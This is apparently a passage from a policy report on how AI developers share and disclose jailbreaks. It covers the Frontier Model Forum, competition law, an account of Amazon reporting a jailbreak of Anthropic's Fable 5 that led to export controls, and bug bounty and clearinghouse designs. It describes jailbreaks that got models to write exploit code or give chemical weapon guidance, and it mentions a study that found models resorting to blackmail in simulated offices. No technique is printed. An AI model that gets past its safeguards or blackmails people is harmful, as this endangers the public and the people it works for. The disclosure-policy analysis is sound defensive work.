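The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers more companies than the exchange did, but outsiders can see much less of it. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, named six members in testimony to a US congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All the members signed the agreement in March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent a year working out what it should cover.

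The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. The first is flaws in models, including jailbreaks and other ways past safeguards. The second is threats, such as who is attacking frontier models and how. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model may report it through the Forum but apparently doesn't have to.

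About a year later, the Forum announced in its *Progress Update* that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says this helped the companies improve their models' safety and security. It also used the material to write guidance on requests that could serve either a defender or an attacker. The update doesn't include the number of reports, repair times or an example of a jailbreak that one member reported and another fixed. As a commenter complained in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement isn't public, so it's hard to know how anyone would enforce it.

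Other evidence suggests that membership does not guarantee strong safeguards. In 2026, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two cheapest models to break, although Google had belonged to the agreement for more than a year. FAR.AI may have used attacks that nobody had shared, so the result does not prove that Google ignored a warning, but it does mean that the Forum's claim of improvement needs supporting figures.

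The agreement also leaves out developers whose models may have the same weaknesses. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Until it does, someone at Microsoft who finds a weakness and wants to warn Mistral or Cohere, as Microsoft did in 2024, has to contact them separately.

The members have reportedly also used the Forum to protect their business. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a second-hand account of a Bloomberg story, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect Chinese companies distilling their models. The companies see this as a security matter, but it is also cooperation among competitors against other competitors, the kind of conduct competition law exists to examine.

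### What competition law allows

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price-fixing. They judge most others, usually including exchanges of information, by weighing the benefits against the damage to competition. A technical report on a jailbreak is therefore fairly safe, but it becomes much riskier if it also reveals when a company will launch its next model or what it will charge.

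US authorities have encouraged this sort of sharing in ordinary computer security. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law, because the information is technical and contains little about prices or plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats and defences. The exemption does not cover boycotts, customer lists or plans for future competition.

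AI developers can't rely entirely on that exemption. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods. The Act's definitions also cover much the same kinds of damage as the CVE definition of a vulnerability, and many jailbreaks don't fit that definition. A jailbreak that makes a model write attack code might qualify, but one that produces instructions for a nerve agent fits the definitions poorly, even though it may be more urgent to share.

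#### Agreeing to hold things back

Rivals can most easily defend an agreement to keep a jailbreak secret until the affected companies have blocked it. The secrecy is temporary and protects the public, and each company is still free to build better safeguards than the others.

An agreement never to publish each other's failures would be harder to defend. Customers choose between models partly on safety, and such an agreement would hide the information they need. Concern about helping attackers would justify withholding the details of an attack, but not the fact that a model failed.

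The agreement with the most legal risk would be one that limits how good safeguards can be. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Some of the carmakers' technical cooperation was lawful, but they broke the law when they used their technical meetings to avoid competing on quality. AI developers would face much less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum standard for safeguards rather than a maximum.

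Good intentions are a weak defence under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that companies can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who want to restrict competition for the sake of safety would probably need Congress to authorise it.

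When companies share intelligence on distillation, one may tell another that certain accounts show signs of copying, and each may then decide for itself whether to close them. But if they agreed to refuse service to a named competitor, it would look like a boycott, even if the competitor had broken every company's terms.

To reduce the risk, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. They can also register a joint research venture under a separate law, which limits a successful plaintiff to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. In Europe, they have to judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits to consumers outweigh its restrictions. Companies can also pass information through a neutral body that removes commercial details, which is roughly the Forum's role.

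The Frontier Model Forum says its system ensures antitrust compliance, but there appears to be no public ruling on the exchange of jailbreaks between AI developers. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Forum called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic carried less risk than most because it covered models already on sale and both companies published their findings.

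### Tests with and without consent

A developer that consents to testing can give testers information and access that no customer gets. Only OpenAI could confirm whether Carlini and colleagues had measured its secret model correctly. In 2025, relaxed safeguards let each company see how the other's models behaved without filters. This is a good way to find weaknesses in a model's training that a classifier would normally mask, but that would matter a great deal if someone got past it.

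But the same arrangement can hide how the finished product performs. The 2025 results don't show how long it would take to get past all of Claude's or ChatGPT's defences at once. The company being tested also has a say in which models to include and what to keep secret, and two companies that hope to test each other again have a reason to soften their criticism.

A company that tests a rival's product without asking can examine the version customers use, whenever it chooses. It can also compare more developers. Microsoft tested models from six other companies within two months. In *Agentic misalignment*, Anthropic tested 16 models from itself, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others in simulated office scenarios, and found harmful behaviour such as blackmail across developers, including in Claude. A comparison that broad would be hard to arrange if every developer had to agree, because those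 expecting the worst results would have the most reason to refuse.

A developer testing a competitor's model from outside sees only requests and answers, so it often can't tell whether a classifier or the model's own training blocked an attack, or whether the competitor changed something during the test. It can also make the competitor look bad by choosing attacks its own model has already learned to resist. If it finds a serious jailbreak and tells nobody, the competitor may never know the test took place.

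The 2024 Google study combined the two approaches. The researchers worked out the attack themselves, warned every company they thought vulnerable, and got OpenAI's approval before taking any of its weights. OpenAI could have refused, but the researchers would still have known about the flaw, and it would still have been there.

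## What happened when Amazon reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5?

In June 2026 Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. Amazon told Anthropic, and its chief executive told the US government, which imposed export controls the next day. Anthropic then withdrew the model from every customer for nearly three weeks. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Amazon's researchers seem to have worked by hand, without an attacking model, but people who automate this work will face the same decisions about whom to tell and when.

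### Amazon's stake in Anthropic

Amazon is both a competitor and a business partner of Anthropic. GeekWire reports that it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Amazon's cloud business sells access to Claude alongside AI models that Amazon develops itself. Amazon was also one of 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use its best hacking models to fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

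These roles give Amazon conflicting incentives. Taking Fable 5 off the market would reduce Amazon's cloud sales and could hurt its investment, but it might also help Amazon's own models. Amazon had good reason to test Fable regardless of competition, because criminals could use a jailbroken model against its customers.

### From release to recall

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous for the general public because of their hacking skills, so the case for selling Fable depended on its safeguards.

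Amazon's researchers got past those safeguards that week. Fable identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was on a call with White House officials about something else. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the jailbreak, and that the officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted attacks posed to banks. Jassy spoke to him the same day. By this account, he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

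The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it, while an official said the two sides had already been talking for hours by then.

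Anthropic received the order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 that afternoon. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic could no longer give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without one. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times.

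American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

### The way back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter allowing this didn't mention Fable.

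Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that controlled technology reaches the wrong people. According to DW, he also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. In its own published list, Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing.

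Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding work. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, the department had recalled a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly.

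### What the parties dispute

Nobody has established whether Amazon tested Fable at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Nolan cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a call about something else. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. The accounts could all be partly true, since officials may have asked a general question before Jassy brought up the jailbreak.

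Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but didn't name them or report what they said. (GeekWire read the same report as counting Amazon among the five.) A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns. The other companies may have confirmed Amazon's finding, reported other problems, or simply complained about a competitor, and each would justify a very different response.

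David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue. The two sides may be describing the same conversation. Amodei was arguing that the finding was minor, and officials who wanted an immediate repair could easily have taken that as a refusal.

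**Why the government acted.** Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group or how officials had learned of it. Anthropic says the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

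Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied any connection. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out, after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted.

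### How serious was the jailbreak?

The administration's argument rests on the abilities of Mythos, the model underlying Fable. Officials told Axios that Mythos had set a new bar for danger and that no other model on the market exceeded it. On this view, a way past Fable's safeguards could give the public abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Sacks argued, according to Tom's Hardware, that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be considered minor. The administration's argument is sound if the jailbreak unlocked those abilities, but it has not published evidence that it did.

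Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the order, called the jailbreak narrow and said the company had seen the technique find only a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic had not mentioned that code in its first statement, which made the finding sound even milder.

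These results are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little uplift, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have done. To find out, an examiner would need to try it on harder targets, where Fable's underlying model is supposed to be much better than its competitors. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion because it had just lost its newest product and filed to go public.

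#### Katie Moussouris's review

Anthropic privately gave the report to Katie Moussouris, co-author of the international disclosure standards, and asked for her opinion. The exact timing is unclear, since Axios puts this after the models went offline, while her own account suggests that she had the report before the order. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to Willison (2026). Her company sells advice on handling security flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

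In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. Anthropic called it a bypass, though only of its safety margin, so she and Anthropic agree about the danger but disagree about whether the safeguard failed. The new classifier is evidence against her view that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, though it hindered defenders as she had predicted.

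Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. According to GeekWire, Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, also commented on its contents, telling the Wall Street Journal that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

#### The open letter

On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, sent a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. The letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media, had about 100 signatures by the next day (Kahn, 2026, in Fortune) and nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included staff of Nvidia, Google, Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued that other models could do the same work and that the order took good tools from defenders while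 attackers kept theirs.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable could demonstrate a flaw, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help. He also said that Amazon wasn't claiming Fable could search something as large as the Linux kernel for all its flaws.

The signatures show how security professionals felt about the policy, but they are much weaker evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed hadn't read the report. If so, they could still argue that AI models already help people find flaws, but they had little basis for their confidence that this particular finding was harmless.

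On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores CJS-0 if other tools already offer the same help. Anthropic's test results would give Amazon's finding that score, and Anthropic would be the one scoring it. Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting the scale, which suggests the two companies could work together on the problem. Amazon has not said publicly how it would score its own finding.

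### Did anyone follow coordinated disclosure?

#### Telling the vendor first

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon notified Anthropic before Jassy made his calls. By Friday evening Anthropic had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the government's order, though its statement didn't name the report's authors. But Kahn, writing three days after the order, said it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic, and neither company appears to have published the date since. If the notice arrived only hours before the call to Bessent, Amazon technically followed the custom of telling the developer first, but Anthropic got little benefit from it.

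Amazon may also have needed permission to run the test, since Anthropic's usage policy forbids bypassing safeguards without the company's authorisation. Anthropic did not complain about the test in either of its public statements. Perhaps Amazon had authorisation as a partner, or Anthropic saw no point in accusing one of its largest investors of breaking its terms.

#### Time to fix it

Fable came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, so even if Amazon found the jailbreak on the first day, Anthropic had at most about two days before the government knew. People who find software flaws usually give developers weeks, and Google's Project Zero gives them seven days even when attackers are already using a flaw. But those are waiting periods before publication, and Amazon published nothing. The main purpose of an embargo is to keep the technique from the public, and Amazon did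 that.

The government's 90-minute deadline is harder to defend. Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new classifier in that time, so an instruction to fix the problem or withdraw the model was in practice an instruction to withdraw it. Anthropic had the classifier ready within 18 days of the order, well under the 30 days it now allows other vendors for serious flaws. Officials might answer that Anthropic considered the finding minor and would not have fixed it without pressure. They could have tested that by setting a deadline of a week or two and restricting the model if Anthropic missed it.

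An immediate shutdown can be right when attackers are already using a jailbreak to do serious harm. According to Nolan's summary of the Semafor report, officials suspected that a China-linked group had used this one. If they had shown Anthropic evidence of this, the company would have had much less reason to argue. Anthropic says the government gave it only a verbal description of the jailbreak and an order that didn't explain the concern.

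Anthropic's conduct as a vendor was mixed. It examined the report and compared the results with other models, as a good vendor should. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially said this was "not a real issue". A vendor may dispute a finding's severity, but it can also reduce the danger in the meantime, for example by temporarily blocking more cybersecurity requests. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic offered to do this. While the technique still worked, Anthropic also showed the report to an expert it had chosen. That was reasonable if Amazon agreed, but a reviewer chosen by both companies would have been more persuasive.

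#### Going to the government

Computer security has no general rule against telling a government about an unfixed flaw, and CERT/CC began with government money. Some laws require vendors to tell the authorities. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and Chinese rules from 2021 give vendors 48 hours to report flaws they learn of. Both put the duty on the vendor, who can explain what it knows and what it is doing about the problem.

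A finder may still have good reason to go to officials directly. A hacking tool can endanger banks and hospitals that have no relationship with its developer, and a government can warn them. If officials ask a company what it thinks of a new model, it can hardly be expected to hide a jailbreak it has just found. A finder also doesn't control what the government does next. If Jassy did stress that every frontier developer had the problem, he was asking for something broader than an order against one of them.

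The problem was that the report went to Bessent, whose job did not include repairing AI safeguards or judging how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, and who belonged to an administration that could take a product off the market. CAISI had the relevant skills and was part of the department that wrote the order. Other agencies did not review the order before it went out, as Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the law didn't require a review. An executive order of 2 June had called for a government clearinghouse for security flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) expected the clearinghouse to handle jailbreaks too, but officials were still setting it up.

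A better norm would let someone who finds a jailbreak send the same report to the vendor and a government's technical experts at the same time. The experts could then ask for the vendor's response before advising anyone to restrict the model. They would still need a way to act within hours in an emergency, but would have to record why they thought it was one.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. A letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the order a significant new use of export controls. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

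The episode may discourage companies from disclosing jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. People who find jailbreaks may also hesitate to report them. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked their company had "snitched". If reporting a modest jailbreak can shut down a partner's main product, a careful employer may tell its researchers to stop looking.

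#### Declaring an interest

When Amazon reported the jailbreak to officials, it should have also told them that it was Anthropic's investor, cloud host and competitor. It may have done so, but nobody has published a record of the calls. Much of this was public knowledge, but an official under pressure may not think of all of it. Sacks publicly called the company that found the jailbreak a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, without mentioning that it also develops competing models.

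A declaration of interests would tell officials how carefully to check Amazon's claim before acting on it, though it would not make the finding more or less true. A declaration from Anthropic would help in the same way when it calls a jailbreak of its own model minor. Amazon's investment in Anthropic counts against the simplest theory, that Amazon wanted to damage a rival. The other companies that called that week are a greater problem because the public doesn't know who they are and so can't weigh their interests.

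## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and what do bounties require?

As an investor and partner, Amazon could take its jailbreak to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise it with the Treasury Secretary. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts and depend on the reporting channels that AI companies publish. Many of those channels exclude jailbreaks or require the finder to keep quiet afterwards.

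### Two surveys of reporting channels

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) checked how 264 companies handle vulnerability reports. They took their sample from product lists that the market analyst Gartner keeps in nine AI categories, then searched the companies' websites and the main bug bounty platforms. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

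These averages make frontier developers look worse than they are, because the sample includes many data-science firms, most of which had no channel. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI flaws.

But a reporting channel is of little use to someone with a jailbreak if the company won't accept jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found acceptance rates of 90% for model extraction (copying a model through its public service), 71% for prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks someone else's AI assistant), 45% for harmful outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. Companies seem more willing to hear about flaws that harm them or their customers than about flaws that harm outsiders. The researchers also looked at 1,130 recorded AI incidents and found that most involved unsafe content, which the policies tend to leave out.

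The FLARE-AI study, by Longpre and colleagues, covered fewer reporting systems in more detail, comparing 12 prominent ones run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, but most forms had a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only two had a field for whether the finder had already published the flaw, although the people who handle reports consider this critical to deciding what to fix first.

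The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine from AI developers. Some of the security researchers tested early versions of a new reporting form on real flaws they had found. People reporting flaws wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones. Many of the AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more didn't know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The group was small and mostly from North America and Europe, but ordinary users are unlikely to know more than people who look for AI flaws.

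Both surveys mainly measured what organisations publish. A company may respond to reports better or worse than its policy, or lack of one, suggests.

### What the developers offer

The main programmes differ most in their confidentiality terms.

| Programme | Who may enter | Pay | Confidentiality | May the finder tell other affected companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biological misuse | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement | Not clearly |
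| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Applicants Anthropic invites | Up to $25,000 in the early 2025 round | Non-disclosure agreement, which still applies after a fix | Not clearly |
| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement; the finder coordinates the date of publication with Anthropic | Yes |
| Google, Meta, xAI | No programme for jailbreaks | None | No agreement to sign | No programme terms forbid it |

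OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March but excluded jailbreaks. It may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy. Jailbreaks for biological misuse go to a private programme, which OpenAI (2026) made permanent in July, doubling the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, so OpenAI can tell if they work for a competitor, but it hasn't said in its announcement whether it would accept them if they do.

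According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the confidentiality agreement for the round that began in April covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited people to attack classifiers it had not yet released. Anthropic kept the programme invite-only so its staff could respond quickly, and moved the participants to a successor programme that May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants from disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

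Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is much more open. The company launched it on the bug bounty platform HackerOne after the model returned to the market in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure led Anthropic to open this channel, since the risk from biological weapons is hardly smaller. They are probably right about the timing. But a working answer about a biological weapon is more dangerous to share than a demonstration on an old software flaw, which gives Anthropic some reason to treat the two differently.

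Anthropic's general bounty is for flaws in its code and infrastructure. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and says it will never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Jailbreaks are out of scope, however, and Anthropic asks people to email them to a separate address. The finder of a biological jailbreak would need the same permission, but it isn't clear that either promise covers someone who reports a jailbreak that way.

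Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google's exclusion is partial. According to Longpre and colleagues, its AI bounty accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but Google directs reports about a model's content elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives, a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google doesn't promise to act on reports made through the form.

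xAI refers such problems to an email address. The universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported there had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but he received only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't prove that xAI ignored the flaw, but he had no way to find out.

### The dispute over confidentiality

The case for a confidentiality agreement is that if a participant posts a jailbreak online, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it. The most harmful answers stay dangerous even after that. Agreements also make sense when a developer shows outsiders a system it hasn't released, as Anthropic did in 2025.

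Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the danger but argue that these agreements restrict much more than it justifies and mostly protect the companies' reputations. Unlike an embargo, an agreement with no end date can keep the public from ever learning that a jailbreak existed or how long the developer took to fix it. It may also stop the finder from privately warning other affected companies. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when they may not be paid.

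The agreements may also deter the people the bounties are meant to attract. Commenters on Hacker News complained that OpenAI's agreement would silence participants and leave them no recourse if the company rejected their work. One wrote that the subject closely matched their interests, but that signing was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled people stay away, but anyone who refuses to sign can still post jailbreaks on social media, where the agreement protects no one.

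Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but let participants notify governments and report a jailbreak to every company whose models it affects. Neither exception would make the technique public, so the danger of an unfixed jailbreak is a weak argument against them. A competitor with the same weakness has good reason to keep the jailbreak quiet until its own model is safe, which should ease a developer's worry about leaks.

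Some finders set their own disclosure terms. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives developers advance notice of universal jailbreaks and other severe safeguard weaknesses but keeps its freedom to publish. It handles most other problems with a model's behaviour separately. The policy is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard that requires independent evaluators to have a disclosure policy. A rival developer could publish a similar policy for the jailbreaks it finds, as Google did for software flaws with Project Zero. The target would then know how long it had before publication and could check whether the rival treated every company alike.

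### British advice on running a programme

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI, sets out principles for programmes that take reports of safeguard bypasses. It distinguishes bounty programmes for these bypasses from disclosure programmes. According to Professional Security, the two bodies drew on NCSC research and on AISI's experience of evaluating frontier safeguards and judging a public contest to break AI agents.

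Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the advice. A developer should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. It should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each one.

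By these principles, OpenAI's biological bounty has a clear scope, because a universal jailbreak must get the model to answer every question in a fixed set. This also means that a dangerous jailbreak that fails on one question may earn only a discretionary award. Google's thumbs-down button falls short of the advice on tracking, because the user gets no acknowledgement.

The two agencies also warned that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. A company that can't fix the flaws it already knows about will gain little from learning about more. The agencies didn't settle how public a programme should be or how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

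### One jailbreak, four companies

Suppose a researcher working alone uses an open-weight model to build a universal jailbreak that gets the current models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to help with biological weapons. She has probably broken all four companies' terms by testing it, and she wants them to fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI pays the most, so she might start there. She would have to apply, wait for a decision and sign the agreement. Speed could matter, because in the GPT-5.5 round the full reward was for the first jailbreak that got the model to answer all five test questions. But once she has submitted her work, she can't be sure she is allowed to tell the other three companies about it. She can apply to Anthropic's private programme, which raises the same uncertainty, or email Anthropic and give up the reward. Google has a button and a legal form for reports, and xAI has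 an email address.

A researcher who wants to stay free to warn all four developers should contact xAI and Google first, though neither would pay her, then email Anthropic, and approach OpenAI last. The bounties encourage her to start with OpenAI, whose agreement may stop her from warning the others.

Nobody coordinates how developers respond to a reported jailbreak, so OpenAI might block the technique within a week while xAI never replies. OpenAI could share the jailbreak through the Frontier Model Forum, but sharing there is voluntary, and xAI is not among the six members the forum's director named. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

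She can still report the jailbreak to CERT/CC or 0DIN, which accept reports about any company's systems and coordinate with other organisations. She may not have heard of them, and neither can make a developer respond.

If her jailbreak had produced help with cyberattacks instead, Anthropic's Fable 5 programme would have let her warn everyone, but OpenAI's public bounty would still have excluded the jailbreak.

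#### The same jailbreak through a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. A researcher would prove her identity, accept a narrow confidentiality agreement and send one report. Outside biologists would check whether the models' answers were dangerous, and the clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak on a standard scale that all the frontier developers had helped write.

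The clearinghouse would then notify the four companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single embargo. If one company had collected examples for training a classifier against the attack, the clearinghouse could host them securely for the other three. When the embargo ended, the researcher could describe her work in general terms under her own name. She would receive a bounty from a fund the companies paid into. Public statistics would show how long each model took to fix.

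This would remove her problem with the order of reports, and it would suit rival developers too. If Google's staff found the jailbreak and an independent body graded it, Anthropic could not easily dismiss the finding as marketing. The two companies would also have less reason to talk directly, which would reduce the competition-law risk.

The clearinghouse couldn't force xAI to repair anything, however, and it couldn't responsibly publish the jailbreak when the embargo ended. It could publish the fact that xAI had missed the deadline, which would embarrass the company, but attackers might also learn which model to try. Because the companies would be funding an organisation that could embarrass them, it would need money that they couldn't withdraw in response. Thieves would also target its files, which would contain unfixed jailbreaks for every major model.

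### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that produces one report and can send it to many organisations. Two members of the team work at CERT, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design.

The form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third question is included because even possessing evidence of such material can be a crime. A finder who answers yes to it is told which authority to contact, and the report ends there. For other flaws, the first two answers determine the rest of the form, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all.

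FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the models named in the report. The finder chooses among them and can also download the report and send it herself. The researcher with the four-company jailbreak could reach all four developers and CERT/CC with one submission. CERT/CC could then coordinate an embargo, as it does for software vulnerabilities.

The form doesn't grade jailbreaks or pay for them. By default it keeps no copy of a report, so there is no central store for thieves to attack. But a finder who ticks too many boxes could send a dangerous technique to a dozen inboxes, and each additional recipient might leak it. For a biological jailbreak, it would be safer to send a short notice first and share the details only with people who can fix or assess it.

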